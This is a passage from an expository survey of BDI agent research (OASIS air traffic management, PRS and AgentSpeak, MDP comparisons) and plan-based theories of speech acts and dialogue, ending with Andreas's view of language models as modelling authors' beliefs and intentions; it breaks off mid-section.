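The last two steps make the program single-minded about its intentions. Suppose a report arrives that an aircraft is late. The program lists ways to make up the time, chooses to increase the aircraft's speed and adds this to its intentions. It then issues the instruction, and drops the intention when the aircraft is back on schedule or can no longer make up the time.

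Rao and Georgeff present this loop as an idealisation, not a practical system. To match the logic exactly, the program would have to work out everything that follows from its beliefs, desires and intentions, and no algorithm is guaranteed to finish that task. They suggest using a theorem prover to check an agent's design in advance, but not to run the agent.

### OASIS

*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes the work that OASIS was meant to support. At major Australian airports, a controller called the Flow Director decided the order in which aircraft landed and told pilots to change speed, alter their path or circle. Sydney could land up to 60 aircraft an hour in good weather, but some combinations of runways reduced this to 12.

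OASIS has an agent for each arriving aircraft and five agents for the airport as a whole. The sequencer puts the aircraft in order and gives each a landing time. The wind modeller predicts winds from the progress of aircraft already on their way, and the trajectory checker checks that proposed instructions keep aircraft far enough apart. A coordinator manages the other agents' tasks, and a user interface communicates with the Flow Director.

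Ljungberg and Lucas work through an example with one runway, where landings must be at least three minutes apart. Two aircraft are coming from the south and one from the north.

| Aircraft | Landing time without instructions | Assigned landing time | Change from the normal speed of 300 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| South 1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | speed up to 320 |
| North | 01:02 | 01:03 | slow down to 280 |
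| South 2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | slow down to 260 |

North is delayed by one minute and South 2 by three, which makes four minutes in total. If South 1 had kept to 01:01, the other two would each have had to land a minute later, and the total would have been six minutes.

North then passes a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent cancels the instruction to slow down, and the aircraft can still land at 01:03. Like Bratman looking for another cab after missing the first, the agent keeps the same end but changes the means. If no change of speed or path could make up the delay, the agent would ask the sequencer for a later time, and South 2 would have to land later too.

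The sequencer is also single-minded. According to Rao and Georgeff, it keeps an order until all the aircraft have landed in that order or it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still meet its landing time, the sequencer doesn't compute a new order. This saves computation and reduces work for people. Ljungberg and Lucas note that Flow Directors don't normally ask a pilot to slow down after asking him to speed up, and a system that recalculated constantly could produce many such reversals.

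The sequencer also limits its deliberation by cutting its search short when it needs an answer sooner. It then uses the best order found so far and adds any remaining aircraft on a first-come, first-served basis. The Flow Director does some of the deliberating too, by choosing from the suitable instructions that an aircraft's agent offers, such as slowing down or circling for six minutes. The agent then adopts the chosen instruction.

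The match with the decision tree is therefore loose. Rao and Georgeff can describe each possible wind as a belief world, each flight path that arrives on time as desired, and the best of these for fuel and performance as intended. But the programmers had made part of this comparison before the program ran, because they gave the aircraft agents only the most fuel-efficient paths to choose from.

By 1992, OASIS could handle simulated traffic based on busy periods at Sydney, with 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995, it was receiving live radar data in trials alongside the airport's normal operations, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. These results suggest that the design could handle realistic amounts of traffic. Neither paper compares delays or fuel use under OASIS with those under human Flow Directors, so they don't show whether OASIS managed arrivals better.

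Rao and Georgeff also describe a simulation of air combat whose developers replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with BDI plans. They report that the time needed to change tactics then fell from two months to less than a day. Some of that gain may have come simply from using a higher-level language.

### From PRS to Jason

OASIS ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky had described in the mid-1980s. A later system, dMARS, kept the same basic design. In 1996, Rao designed a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), to help relate these systems to the logics. Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), made AgentSpeak one of the most popular languages for writing agents.

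A plan in these systems has a triggering event, a condition and a body that lists what to do. OASIS has one for checking an aircraft's progress, and a simplified version in AgentSpeak's notation might be:

```
+arrived(Checkpoint, Time)
    : expected(Checkpoint, Expected) & limit(Limit)
      & Time - Expected > Limit
    <- !make_new_plan.
```

When the agent learns that the aircraft has reached a checkpoint, it compares the arrival time with the expected time. If the aircraft is late by more than the limit, the agent adopts the goal of making a new plan.

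Such programs leave out much of the theory. In the simplified PRS that Rao and Georgeff present, beliefs are a list of plain facts about the present. An agent can record that the wind is 20 knots, but not that it is either 10 or 20 knots, and the agent attaches no probabilities to its beliefs. It also doesn't work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it avoids the problem of logical omniscience.

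The programs record what each step is for, a part of Bratman's theory that the logic's sets of worlds leave out. PRS stores an intention as a stack, with a main plan at the bottom and the smaller plans that serve it on top. North's stack might have "land at 01:03" below "slow down to 280 knots". If slowing down fails, the agent still has the plan that step was meant to serve, so it can look for another way to land on time.

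The larger limitation is that programmers have to write the plans in advance. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, argue that the lack of planning seriously limits how well common BDI agents deal with unforeseen events. Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006), in *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, observe that many of these systems have no built-in way to check in advance how a plan would turn out. An agent may therefore start a plan whose first step makes the second impossible. Both groups add planning components to BDI systems to address this.

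The panel discussion that Georgeff and colleagues published in 1999 raised further criticisms. The model's principles had barely changed since the mid-1980s. It seemed unsuited to systems that learn, and it had no specific provision for dealing with other agents. Unlike logic programming, it also lacked an agreed account of how its programs compute.

Pollack replied that Bratman's claim about intentions only concerns how agents avoid considering too many options. The claim has to be compatible with some theory of learning and cooperation, but doesn't have to provide one. This is a fair defence, though it gives little help to someone building an agent that learns. She also identified a gap closer to Bratman's own theory. As far as she knew, nobody had investigated when an agent should fill in the details of a partial plan.

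Milind Tambe spoke for researchers working on Soar, a model of human cognition. He thought its main parts closely matched those of BDI systems, and that the operators Soar selects corresponded to intentions. But Soar could also learn by storing the results of its problem-solving for later use, and he saw nothing similar in BDI systems.

Georgeff argued that software increasingly had to work in changing conditions with partial information, which made BDI designs more relevant. He added that a program that never reconsidered did better than Tileworld's cautious agent in a slow world. Its performance fell quickly, however, as the world sped up. He also argued that dividing a system into agents limits how far uncertainty spreads. For example, if one aircraft agent in OASIS fails, the others keep working.

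### Policies in place of intentions

The panel also asked how BDI compares with treating an agent as a utility maximiser. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem in these terms by specifying the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

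A complete policy is difficult to compute, but an agent that has one doesn't need intentions. At each step, it looks up the action for its current state. If the wind blows it off course, it looks up the action for its new position.

Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), measure this difficulty in a simple Tileworld, where an agent scores by reaching holes. On an *n* × *n* grid, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 states, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons put the limit for a direct solution at a grid of about 4 × 4 or 5 × 5.

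They therefore gave the MDP agents simplified versions of larger grids. Some of these agents considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, which let it see three squares in each direction. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best MDP agent, which considered three holes, did better than the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better when the world changed slowly, and it never did worse than the two MDP approximations they compared it with.

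Simari and Parsons call this work preliminary and their approximations crude. The results show that an agent can do better with a rough method for the whole problem than with an exact method for a small part of it. The experiment did not test more sophisticated approximations on large grids, so it doesn't show that BDI agents would beat them.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to translate between MDP policies and BDI plans. To get a plan from a policy, they follow the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until they reach a state more valuable than those around it. That state is the intention, and the actions that led there are the plan. To get a policy from a plan, they give the steps rewards that increase towards the goal, such as 1, 2 and 3. A standard algorithm then computes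 values for the other states, so that an agent pushed off the path will head back to it.

A BDI agent's plans are certain to agree with the best policy only if the agent chooses both its goal and its plan to maximise expected utility. But BDI agents usually choose a goal before working out how to reach it, so they would need to know what resources each goal would require before planning for it. OASIS reduces this problem by having each aircraft's agent send the sequencer the earliest and latest times the aircraft could land. The sequencer then avoids assigning impossible times, although it still doesn't have exact figures for the fuel each time would require.

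Simari and Parsons describe their translations as theoretical. Anyone who already has the best policy can use it, and building a complete policy from a BDI agent's choices would take at least as much work as solving the MDP. They hope BDI plans could help by showing which states to group together, for example all the positions within one room.

The translation also leaves out commitment. Suppose an agent is walking to one hole and slips onto a square from which another hole is a slightly better choice. An agent following a policy switches to the second hole at once, because its earlier direction doesn't affect its next move. A BDI agent continues to the first unless something makes it reconsider. If the policy is optimal and covers everything that matters, the BDI agent gains nothing by persisting.

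A policy might not cover other agents, for example. South 2 can plan to land at 01:06 only if North keeps to 01:03. A single policy for all the aircraft could allow for this, but each extra aircraft multiplies the number of states. A designer could instead add the assigned landing time to North's state, so that North's policy takes account of what the other aircraft expect. The assigned time would then function much like an intention. Probabilities and utilities therefore make a separate intention unnecessary in principle, but an agent that can't compute a complete policy, or has to be predictable to others, needs something very like an intention.

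### Partial belief and partial intention

If beliefs can come in degrees, perhaps intentions can too. The philosopher Richard Holton develops this idea in "Partial Belief, Partial Intention" (2008), which he summarises in his *Bibliography*. Philosophers have asked whether intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Holton thinks they have framed this question badly because they have considered only outright belief.

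In the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) suggests that Bratman's view has a problem. If people can intend things without the matching beliefs, it is not obvious how their intentions help them coordinate, or why those intentions have to be consistent.

Holton's answer is partial intention, which relates to outright intention much as partial belief relates to outright belief. Suppose someone with overdue library books plans to return them but also plans to renew them online, so she packs both the books and her laptop. She will not do both, so two outright intentions would conflict. Yet she isn't irrational to plan for both. Holton would say that she partially intends each.

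Her case may not require a new kind of state. She might have one outright intention, to deal with the books, and a conditional plan for doing so, like Phil's plan for the poll. She will return them if she gets to the library and renew them if she doesn't. This would explain why she packs both things and why she isn't inconsistent. The explanation works less well if she has no idea what will decide between the two plans. But a defender of partial intentions also has to explain how partially intending to renew the books differs from outright intending to keep that option open.

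Holton thinks the main relations between intention and belief are norms rather than part of what an intention is. The bookstore example fits this view, because a man who expects to forget to stop can still intend to stop, even if something is wrong with his plan.

In "Intention as a Model for Belief", Holton questions the probabilities themselves. He argues that beliefs, like intentions, are stable, outright states that let people with limited minds plan and coordinate. He doubts that people have anything like credences, the precise degrees of belief that decision theorists use. If he is right, people's beliefs are more like the plain facts stored in PRS than the 0.6 and 0.4 in the decision tree. A pilot would plan on a light wind until something made her reconsider, just as she would keep to a landing time she had chosen.

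## Requests and questions as planned actions

In OASIS, an aircraft's agent asks the sequencer for a later landing time if it can't make up a delay. It asks because a programmer wrote that step into its plans. A more general agent would have to work out when asking would help, whom to ask and what to say. In the 1970s, researchers in Toronto and elsewhere began to treat this as an ordinary planning problem. They saw an utterance as an action that a speaker chooses for its effects on what the hearer believes and wants. They built on the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and H. P. Grice.

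### Austin on what speakers do

Austin noticed that some sentences don't describe anything. Someone who says "I do" at her wedding is getting married, not reporting a marriage. What she says is neither true nor false, though it can go wrong in other ways, for example if she is already married. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin went on to argue that people act whenever they speak, and he distinguished three acts in each utterance.

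- The locutionary act is uttering those words with that meaning.
- The illocutionary act is what she does in uttering them, which here is to warn Ruth.
- The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by uttering them, such as persuading Ruth to cycle.

If Ruth understands the warning but still walks to the bus stop, her sister has warned her but not persuaded her. "Speech act" now usually means the illocutionary act, which here is the warning.

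The words alone often don't settle which illocutionary act a speaker performs. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, give the example of a guest at a party who says "We have to get up early tomorrow". She could be simply stating a fact, giving the host an excuse, or asking the person she came with to leave too. Which act she performs seems to depend on what she intends.

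### Grice on what speakers mean

Grice proposed in 1957 that meaning something by an utterance is a matter of having a certain kind of intention. He later divided that intention into three clauses. A speaker means something if she intends:

1. that a hearer respond in a certain way, for instance by believing or doing something;
2. that the hearer recognise that she intends this;
3. that the hearer respond at least partly because he recognises it.

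An intention of this kind is a communicative intention in the strict sense. Each clause excludes some cases. If Ruth mumbles "It's late" in her sleep and her sister gets up to look at the clock, the words have an effect, but Ruth didn't intend any, so the first clause isn't met.

The second clause excludes hidden intentions. In one of Grice's examples, a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect that man. The trick depends on the detective not noticing this intention. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, use another of Grice's cases, in which someone gets rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a coin out of the window. If the visitor runs after the money without realising why it was thrown, nobody has told him to leave.

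Grice illustrated the third clause with the story of Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions, so in Grice's view Herod shows her that John is dead, but this does not count as meaning it. If he had only said "John is dead", she would have had to rely on recognising his intention.

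This clause is the most disputed. If a friend invites you to play squash and you hold up a bandaged leg, you seem to mean that you can't play, even though your friend can tell that from the leg.

P. F. Strawson argued in 1964 that the three clauses together are still too weak, with a case like this. A man wants his neighbour to believe that the cellar has rats, so he scatters false evidence there. He knows the neighbour is watching, but the neighbour thinks he is watching unobserved. The man expects the neighbour to reason that nobody would go to such trouble without wanting him to know about a real problem. All three clauses hold, yet the man isn't openly telling his neighbour anything. A fourth clause could require the neighbour to recognise the second intention, but a more elaborate trick would then call for a fifth.

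Other philosophers stopped this series by appealing to mutual belief. Two people mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Programs can't store an endless list of beliefs, but they need several levels. Cohen and Perrault count two levels for a disagreement, because an agent must represent its own belief and the other agent's. A liar needs three, because he must track what his victim thinks he believes, and someone who suspects a lie needs four. Cohen had earlier represented mutual belief with a circular data structure, which holds every level in a finite space.

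### A request as an operator

Planning programs of the time described each action by an operator, which lists the action's preconditions and effects. Moving from one place to another, for example, requires the agent to be at the first place and results in the agent being at the second. Cohen and Perrault wrote operators of the same kind for speech acts. Their final version of a request is, in simplified notation:

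```
REQUEST(speaker, hearer, act)
    can-do precondition:  hearer can do act
    want precondition:    speaker believes speaker wants
                          to make this request
    effect:               hearer believes speaker believes
                          speaker wants act
```

The effect of a request is only that the hearer knows what the speaker wants. He may refuse, and the speaker will still have made a request, as Austin's distinction requires. Cohen and Perrault add a step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, to make the hearer want to act. It succeeds if the hearer believes that the speaker wants him to do something and that he can do it. They admit that this makes persuasion look trivially easy.

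Suppose a planning program is in a room with John and wants him to be outside. It works backwards from the goal:

1. John would be outside if he moved from the room to the corridor.
2. To do that, he has to be in the room, which the program believes he is. He also has to want to move, which it doesn't believe.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to move, if he believed that he could and that the program wanted him to.
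4. The program believes that John knows he can move. A REQUEST would let him know that it wants him to.
5. The request's own preconditions hold. John can leave, and the program wants to make the request because the request is now part of its plan.

The program can therefore ask John to leave without needing a special rule about when to speak. If the door had been stuck, the same search might have led it to a physical action instead, such as picking up a crowbar.

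This derivation also explains some conditions that the philosopher John Searle listed for requests. One is that a request is pointless if the hearer is obviously going to do the thing anyway. This follows from step 2, because if John already wanted to leave, the program would not need steps 3 and 4. Another is that a sincere speaker wants the hearer to do what she asks. Here, the program plans the request because of that want.

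Cohen and Perrault use "want" without distinguishing between wishing, hoping, desiring and intending, and Perrault and Allen treat "want" and "intend" as the same. But the program's want in step 5 behaves like one of Bratman's intentions, because the program has it simply by having adopted a plan that includes the request. Its want for John to be outside, by contrast, could be an ordinary desire that it has chosen to pursue. Cohen and Levesque's later logic separates goals from intentions. Their *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory* uses that approach to explain why saying "I request you…" makes a request, while "I lie to you that…" defeats itself.

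### Questions and messages through other people

A question is a request for information, so a planner should be able to form one by combining REQUEST with INFORM, the operator for telling someone something. But INFORM requires the speaker to have a definite statement to pass on. A planner that needs to ask Joe where Mary is can't plan for him to say that she is in the kitchen, because that would require it to have the answer already.

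The program therefore needs to believe that Joe knows where Mary is without knowing what he believes. Cohen and Perrault distinguish three things that an agent might believe about a train:

| What someone believes | In logical form |
|---|---|
| It leaves from gate 8 | BELIEVE(gate = 8) |
| It has a gate | BELIEVE(∃*x*: gate = *x*) |
| Of some particular gate, that the train leaves from it | ∃*x*: BELIEVE(gate = *x*) |

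The position of ∃*x* ("there is an *x*") relative to the belief operator distinguishes knowing that a train has a gate from knowing which gate it is. A new operator, INFORMREF, represents telling someone this second kind of fact, and it requires the speaker to know the answer. The program can plan for Joe to tell it where Mary is. If he doesn't yet want to, the program can request that he do so by asking "Where is Mary?"

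Requests to pass on a request, such as telling John "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is", were a harder test. In an earlier version of REQUEST, the precondition was that the speaker believes the hearer can do the act. To plan one request inside another, the program therefore had to believe beforehand that John thought Tom knew where the key was. This requirement is too strong, since people often pass messages through strangers. Cohen and Perrault removed "speaker believes" from the precondition, so that only the planner's own belief about Tom matters. John can pick up that belief from the request, because he can assume that nobody would make it without thinking that Tom knew.

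Their theory of belief is cruder. Agents are logically omniscient, as in the logics of intention, and they adopt any belief they learn someone else holds. A program could therefore lie to John, learn that he believed the lie, and then start to believe it too.

### The clerk at the railway station

Hearers also have to reason about plans. Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, consider a clerk whose job is to help people catch or meet trains. A traveller asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers "At 6:15 at Gate 7". She didn't ask for the gate, but someone who asks when a train leaves probably wants to take it, and to do so she has to find it. The clerk looks for obstacles in her plan and removes one that she hasn't mentioned.

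The same reasoning makes sense of incomplete sentences. If the traveller says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", the clerk can proceed as follows:

1. She is asking about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as its time of arrival or departure.
2. The station is in Toronto, so a train whose destination is Windsor must be leaving.
3. She therefore probably wants to board it, since people who come to meet trains ask about arrivals.
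4. She knows when it leaves but may not know where from.
5. The useful reply is "Gate 8".

If she asks "When is the Windsor train?", she could be catching a train to Windsor or meeting one from there. The clerk then has a new goal, to find out which she means. He can plan a question ("The train to Windsor?") and go back to hers when he has the answer.

Perrault and Allen extended this reasoning to indirect speech acts, in which someone performs one act by means of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities, but it can serve as a request. Other theorists had proposed rules that linked such forms directly to requests, such as a rule that speakers can request an action by asking whether the hearer can do it. These rules had to list each form separately and didn't cover "Is the salt near you?" Perrault and Allen instead relied on the hearer's ability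 to infer plans. Being near the salt makes it easier to pass, so a question about it may be part of a plan to get it. "Does he want to pass the salt?", asked about a third person, fails as a request to the hearer because the answer wouldn't help the speaker get the hearer to pass it.

Perrault and Allen's account also distinguishes helping someone from doing what she asked. Suppose a friend says "Can you tell me the secret?" You might take this as a question about whether you are free to tell, work out that she would like to know the secret, and kindly tell her. Or you might recognise that she *intends* you to work this out and to tell her for that reason. She has made a request only in the second case. To represent this difference, Perrault and Allen take ordinary rules for inferring plans, such as "if she wants to do something, she probably wants its effects", and apply them to what the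 speaker wants the hearer to recognise. The result is close to Grice's second clause, in a form that a program can use.

Several inferences are usually possible, so the program ranks them. It gives a low rating to a plan whose effects already hold, so it doesn't conclude that "Can you pass the salt?" is an attempt to learn something obvious. It gives a higher rating to plans that lead to an expected goal, such as boarding a train. Context can still support the literal reading. For example, a parent leaving a child at the station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" only to check that the child knows.

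The program took simple typed English and reported which speech acts it had recognised. Perrault and Allen say it could handle all the examples in their article. This shows that the rules work together on the cases that inspired them, but not how often they would correctly interpret what people say at a real information desk.

### Planning the words

Cohen and Perrault's planner chose speech acts but not the words to express them. In the early 1980s, Douglas Appelt wrote KAMP, a program that chose both. He was especially interested in sentences that serve several goals at once.

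In one of Appelt's examples, a robot wants John to remove a pump. John needs a wrench, and the robot believes that he doesn't know which tool to use or where it is. The robot could make the request and then give him the two pieces of information in separate sentences. But KAMP looks for ways to make one action also achieve the goal of another, and it produces "Remove the pump with the wrench in the toolbox." The verb conveys the request, "with the wrench" identifies the tool, and "in the toolbox" gives its location.

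To plan such a phrase, KAMP had to reason about what John would know after hearing it. It used a logic of knowledge and action based on possible worlds, so a single noun phrase could require a long proof. The program showed that planning could extend from a physical goal down to individual words, but it was too slow to be practical for producing text.

Other programs planned longer texts. Kathleen McKeown's TEXT, from the same period, followed standard patterns, such as saying what kind of thing something is, then describing its parts and giving an example. The resulting paragraphs were readable, but a program that only fills in a pattern has no record of why each sentence is there, so it can't do much if the reader doesn't understand.

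Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris developed a program that advised people on improving their Lisp code. It might recommend replacing one command with another and then compare the two to persuade the user. It kept the plan behind its explanation, including the goal each part served and the other methods it could have used. If the user asked "Why?", the program could find the recommendation in question and try another way of supporting it. PRS keeps its stack of plans for a similar reason.

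Moore and Martha Pollack argued in 1992 that a description of how sentences relate in content can't replace this record. Their example was "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." Bush's support for business would be a cause of the veto. A speaker might mention it to explain the veto or to convince a doubtful hearer that it will happen. If the hearer remains doubtful, only the attempt to convince has failed, so a program needs a record of which purpose it had.

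### Discourse and shared plans

Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed in 1986 that conversations and texts have a structure because their parts have purposes. Their theory has three components. The linguistic structure divides the words into segments, the intentional structure relates the purposes of those segments, and the attentional state records which objects are currently in focus.

One of Grosz and Sidner's examples is a conversation between an expert and an apprentice who has to remove a flywheel from an air compressor. The apprentice must loosen two screws and then pull the wheel off. He can't find one of the screws, so part of the conversation is about finding it. Finding the screw contributes to loosening the screws, which contributes to removing the wheel. Grosz and Sidner say that the larger purpose "dominates" the smaller one. Their other relation, "satisfaction-precedence",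 holds when one purpose has to be achieved before another, as loosening the screws has to come before pulling off the wheel. They think these two relations are enough to describe how a conversation is structured, however many kinds of purpose people have.

The attentional state works like a stack. When a new segment of the conversation begins, its objects go on top, and they come off when the segment ends. Suppose the expert and the apprentice have finished with the screws on the wheel, and the expert is explaining a tool for removing the wheel. If he says "Tighten the screw", the apprentice will look for a screw on the tool, even though they talked about the wheel's screws for much longer. The purposes of a conversation can therefore help explain what its words refer to.

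Grosz and Sidner supported their theory mainly by analysing examples. Rebecca Passonneau and Diane Litman later asked groups of seven people to divide 20 spoken stories into segments according to what the speaker was trying to do. The participants' divisions agreed more than chance would explain but were far from identical. This is some evidence that listeners recognise a speaker's purposes, though perhaps not a single structure with exact boundaries.

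The expert and the apprentice also have a plan together. In 1990, Grosz and Sidner argued that combining two people's individual plans doesn't always produce a joint one. For example, two children might build a tower together, one with blue blocks and the other with red. Neither plans to build the two-coloured tower alone, and neither simply uses the other as a tool. Grosz and Sidner described the children as having a shared plan, which consists of their beliefs and intentions about what they will do together. Among other things, they mutually believe that a certain way of dividing the work will succeed and that each intends to do her part.

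Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a fuller version in 1996, in which shared plans can be partial. Two people can agree to cook dinner before choosing any recipes, much as Bratman can intend to fly home before deciding how to reach the airport. If one is making the starter and the other the main course, each must intend to do their own part and also intend *that* the other succeed. This gives each a reason not to use the only large pan when the other needs it, and to help if something goes wrong. Bratman's own theory of shared activity has a similar requirement. If two friends intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it red and the other blue, their intentions can't yet guide the work.

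Shared plans also explain much of what people say to each other. If the cooks have not settled who will buy the fish, their plan has a gap, and either can propose a way to fill it.

### A standard for software agents

Agents written by different companies can only work together if they understand one another's messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published a language for this purpose. It labels each message with a speech act, such as "inform" or "request", and defines the acts by the mental states of the sender and receiver. Its definition of informing is:

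⟨*i*, inform(*j*, φ)⟩
- precondition: B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)
- rational effect: B*ⱼ*φ

Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of φ only if *i* believes φ and does not believe that *j* already has a view about φ, whether definite (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). By sending the message, *i* can expect *j* to come to believe φ, which is called the "rational effect", but *j* doesn't have to do so. For example, North's agent could inform the sequencer that it will land at 01:03 only if it believed this and did not think that the sequencer already had a view about it.

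Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can check whether an agent follows such a definition. The sequencer can check that North's agent has sent "inform, landing at 01:03", but not whether the agent believes it will land then. A standard should allow someone to test whether a product complies with it, but companies have little reason to reveal their code, and even with the code, a tester might find nothing that corresponds to a belief. Michael Wooldridge made a similar argument the same year. Testing compliance would require a general method for working out what any given program believes, and none existed.

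Singh also thought the definitions suited cooperative agents better than competing ones. A selling agent may have good commercial reasons to hide what it wants or to say things it doubts. Under the FIPA definition, a false "inform" from such an agent is a misuse of the language, even though its rivals cannot detect the misuse.

His remedy was to define messages by the public commitments they create. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a condition, and all the parties can record it. By sending its message, North's agent would commit to the sequencer to land at 01:03. If it lands at 01:09, the record shows a violation. The creditor can release the debtor from a commitment, and the debtor may be able to cancel it, perhaps with a penalty.

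This is a different sense of "commitment" from Bratman's. In his sense, Ruth is committed to taking the 11.20 as soon as she intends to, but she owes it to nobody. Once she has promised to ring her sister from the bus, she also has a public commitment, which still holds even if she secretly changes her mind about ringing.

Commitments are more useful for checking messages than for planning them. An honest mistake about the landing time breaks the commitment just as a lie does. Singh later added that someone who informs another is also committed to believing what she says and to having some reason for it. This distinguishes lies from mistakes, but the added commitments are again hard to check. An agent also can't work out from a list of commitments when a message would be useful. It still has to reason about what the other agent wants and is likely to believe. The two accounts can be combined,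 with commitments defining what a message publicly counts as and the agent's beliefs and goals explaining why it sends one.

Many programmers used FIPA's labels without following its logic. JADE, a popular toolkit for building agents, delivers a message marked "inform" without checking what the sender believes.

### Why plan-based dialogue did not scale

Hobbs and Evans (1980), in *Conversation As Planned Behavior*, called planning perhaps the most promising hypothesis for the study of conversation. Two decades later, Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, listed a range of systems built on this hypothesis, including ones that advised students on courses, routed trains and planned evacuations. He also listed the problems that remained.

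The program's first guess about a plan may be wrong, because the same question can fit several plans. In Blaylock's example, someone asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If he has just glanced at his bare wrist, a good answer is the time. If he is arguing with a friend about what kind of watches robots tend to have, a good answer is the brand. If he and the robot are trapped in a burning room and he is collecting parts for an invention, a good answer is "Yes". Most systems had no specific way to recover when they chose the wrong plan, and they couldn't follow someone who moved back and forth between several plans.

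Tracking every possible plan takes a lot of computation. If five inferences are plausible at each step, there are 15,625 possible chains of six steps. The railway clerk can ignore most of them because he can expect nearly everyone to be catching or meeting a train. In a less restricted setting, a program has less reason to rule chains out.

People seem to consider one explanation of someone's actions at a time. Blaylock describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants read about a man's actions one by one and said what they thought he was doing. They gave a single guess even when the evidence was ambiguous, sometimes a vague one like "getting something to eat", and replaced it when a later action didn't fit. Most plan-recognition programs instead generated many hypotheses and eliminated them as evidence came in. Blaylock's system keeps one guess and changes as little of it as possible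 when it turns out to be wrong.

His method requires designers to describe each new subject. A program that helps with emergency calls needs information about what rescuing a person involves, what each step requires and how callers might refer to it. Blaylock reports that the core of TRIPS, the dialogue system he worked on, moved successfully to several subjects, but its designers still had to supply this information for each one. Language adds further difficulties, because a caller may describe in one phrase what the program treats as several actions, or say something whose literal meaning doesn't help. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a secretary tells a businessman that the tax office is on the phone. He replies "I'm not here", and she understands that she should tell the caller he is out.

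Builders of everyday services often avoided these problems by limiting the conversation. A program that sells train tickets can keep a form with fields for the origin, destination and date, and ask about whichever is empty. It doesn't need to work out why the caller is travelling, but it also can't tell her, as the clerk could, that she will need Gate 7.

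## Andreas's model of language generation and its test on an invented encyclopedia

Plan-based dialogue programs worked out what to say from a speaker's goals, and their designers had to describe the goals and plans for each subject. Andreas starts from text people have already written. He treats each text as the result of its author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and asks what a program could learn about those states by predicting the text.

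A language model trained only on text has no direct evidence of what any author believed or wanted. People often cite this to argue that such a model can't learn how language serves people's goals, and some errors seem to support them. In a sample Andreas gives from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child. The sentences are grammatical, but no author with coherent beliefs would write them together.

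Other samples are more coherent. In one, Pat is a physicist watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, and she predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Andreas makes Pat someone who has never seen the demonstration, she predicts that the ball will land first, and the text adds that she is wrong.

### From authors to text

Andreas describes how people produce text in three steps. The symbol ~ stands for a random draw from a distribution.

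1. An author with beliefs *B* and desires *D* comes from a population: (*B*, *D*) ~ *p*_agent(*B*, *D*)
2. The author forms a communicative intention *I* that fits those beliefs and desires: *I* ~ *p*_intention(*I* | *B*, *D*)
3. The author expresses the intention in an utterance *U*: *U* ~ *p*_utterance(*U* | *I*)

For example, Ruth believes her bus may be late and wants a seat at the lecture. She forms the intention to tell her friend both things and writes "Might be late, save me a seat?" Someone else with the same intention might write "Bus trouble. Keep a chair for me."

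A collection of text contains only the utterances. The probability of any one of them is a sum over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to it:

*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*_agent(*B*, *D*) × *p*_intention(*I* | *B*, *D*) × *p*_utterance(*U* | *I*)

The training texts are samples from *p*(*U*). Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of this distribution, meaning it also gives some probability to texts that never appeared in training.

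To predict the next word well, a model must account for who might be writing. Andreas uses the opening "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Suppose, for illustration, that one author in 10,000 believes rutabagas are sentient and has a 1 in 100 chance of beginning a text this way, while each of the others has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so as a joke. Believers would then write about 91% of the texts that begin with these words. A good prediction therefore depends mostly on what else believers think, even though they are rare in the population.

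*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) makes a similar point about personas, which it defines as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

The hidden variable need not be an author, however. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of model, in which each document first gets a hidden context, such as a scene set in a bar, and the words then depend on it. A program that fails to retain this context might continue a later sentence with "three course menu". A model can predict better by inferring any hidden facts that affect the text, so further evidence is needed to show that it represents an author's state of mind.

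Andreas therefore makes two claims about language models:

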